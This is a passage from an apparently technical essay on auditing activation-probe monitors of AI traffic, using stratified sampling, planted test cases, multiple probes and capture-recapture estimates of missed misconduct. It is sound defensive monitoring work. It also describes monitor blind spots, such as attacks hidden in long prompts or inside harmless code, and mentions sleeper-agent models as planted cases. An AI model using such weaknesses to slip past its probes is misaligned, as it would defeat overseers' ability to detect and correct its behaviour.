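True cases are usually more common among exchanges that score just below the threshold than among those with very low scores. In the score bands introduced earlier, 4 of the 5 misses are among the 90,004 exchanges just below the threshold, and the fifth is among the 899,902 with the lowest scores. An operator can keep the number of inspections the same but take more of them from the band just below the threshold.

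To estimate the total number of misses, the operator has to correct for the uneven sampling. A case found in a group where one exchange in five was inspected counts as 5, and a case found where one in 30 was inspected counts as 30. In general, the estimate is

M̂ = Σ 1/p_i,

where p_i is the chance that the operator would inspect missed case i, and the sum covers the cases found. Without this correction, the audit would exaggerate the importance of misses near the threshold.

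The table compares three ways of using the same 49,495 inspections. The true total is 5, and the typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated total.

| Inspected just below the threshold | Inspected among the lowest scores | Chance of finding a miss | Typical error | Misses still possible among the lowest scores if none found there |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,500 (evenly spread) | 44,995 | 23% | 9.7 | about 58 |
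| 19,000 | 30,495 | 63% | 6.6 | about 87 |
| 40,000 | 9,495 | 91% | 9.9 | about 280 |

Moving some inspections towards the threshold helps both to find misses and to count them. Moving most of them there makes the audit very likely to find a miss, but the count is no more accurate than with an even spread, because one miss has a very low score. The operator will rarely find that miss, and when they do, it counts as about 95 misses.

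The last column matters most when the probe has a serious blind spot. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, and a probe for one kind of misconduct may give another kind its lowest scores. Such misses may fall far from the threshold, so an audit that looked mostly at borderline scores could report good results even if the probe missed an entire category.

An operator could also divide the traffic by features other than score, reserving part of the sample for very long sessions, rarely used languages, new tools or customers whose work differs from the training data. If 1% of exchanges are very long, a uniform 5% audit of a million exchanges covers only about 500 of the long ones. Inspecting 5,000 of them instead would add about 45,000 units and reduce the largest miss rate consistent with finding no misses from about 0.6% to 0.06%.

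### Planting known cases

An operator can measure recall with much less work by planting true cases and counting how many the probe flags. The operator knows where these cases are and doesn't have to search for them. If the probe flags 95 of 100 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. If it flags all of 59 planted cases, the operator can be 95% confident that its recall on cases of that kind exceeds 95%. The random audit used 495,000 units, and its result was still consistent with a recall of 61%.

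Planted cases are also good for testing suspected weaknesses. Kramár and colleagues' long prompts were in effect planted attacks, since the researchers put harmful requests inside harmless code. An operator could put the same request into prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, add a joke, or spread the request over several turns, and see where recall begins to fall. This requires running the monitored model on the planted text, but very little detailed inspection.

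The results apply only to the kinds of cases that the operator thought to plant. The sleeper agents were planted cases too, and the probes' AUROC above 99% on them may have reflected the way Anthropic created them. Similarly, if an operator uses the same language model to write both the training data and the planted cases, the planted cases may share the wording that the probe learned to recognise, which would make the measured recall too high. Real incidents found through user complaints, server logs or outside researchers are a useful check, because they were not selected using the probe.

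An operator should also plant some cases directly into the second-stage inspection, bypassing the probe. If the inspection wrongly clears true cases, an audit based on it will undercount the probe's misses.

### Using several unlike probes

A second probe can catch some of the cases the first misses if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has 80% recall and flags 1% of harmless exchanges, independently of the first probe. It would catch 4 of the 5 missed cases and escalate about 9,900 more exchanges. This would take about 100,000 more units, or about 28,000 for each extra case that the inspection confirms. Lowering the first probe's threshold to include the next score band would take about 250,000 units per extra case. The cascade with two probes would still use about one-fiftieth as many units as inspecting everything.

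Two probes trained on the same examples from neighbouring layers are unlikely to give this benefit, because they would probably learn the same shortcuts. The operator could vary the training data, the pooling rule, the layers or the behaviour that each probe targets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests combining several specialised deception probes but leaves testing this to future work. The operator could also add a small text classifier, since its mistakes may differ more from a probe's than a second probe's would.

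Two probes can also help estimate how many cases both have missed, using a method that ecologists developed to count animals. If the first probe flags n₁ true cases, the second flags n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N̂ = n₁ n₂ / m.

In the example, the first probe flags 95 cases, the second flags 80, and 76 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 95 × 80 / 76 = 100, which is correct. The two probes together found 99 cases, so the operator would conclude that both missed about one.

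This works only if the probes' errors are independent. Suppose the second probe instead catches 79 of the first probe's 95 cases and only 1 of its 5 misses. Together they find 96 cases, and the estimate is 95 × 80 / 79 ≈ 96.2. The operator would conclude that almost nothing is missing, when 4 cases remain. The estimate doesn't count cases that neither probe can detect, so agreement between the probes is reassuring only if the operator has also tested the same traffic with a random audit or planted cases.
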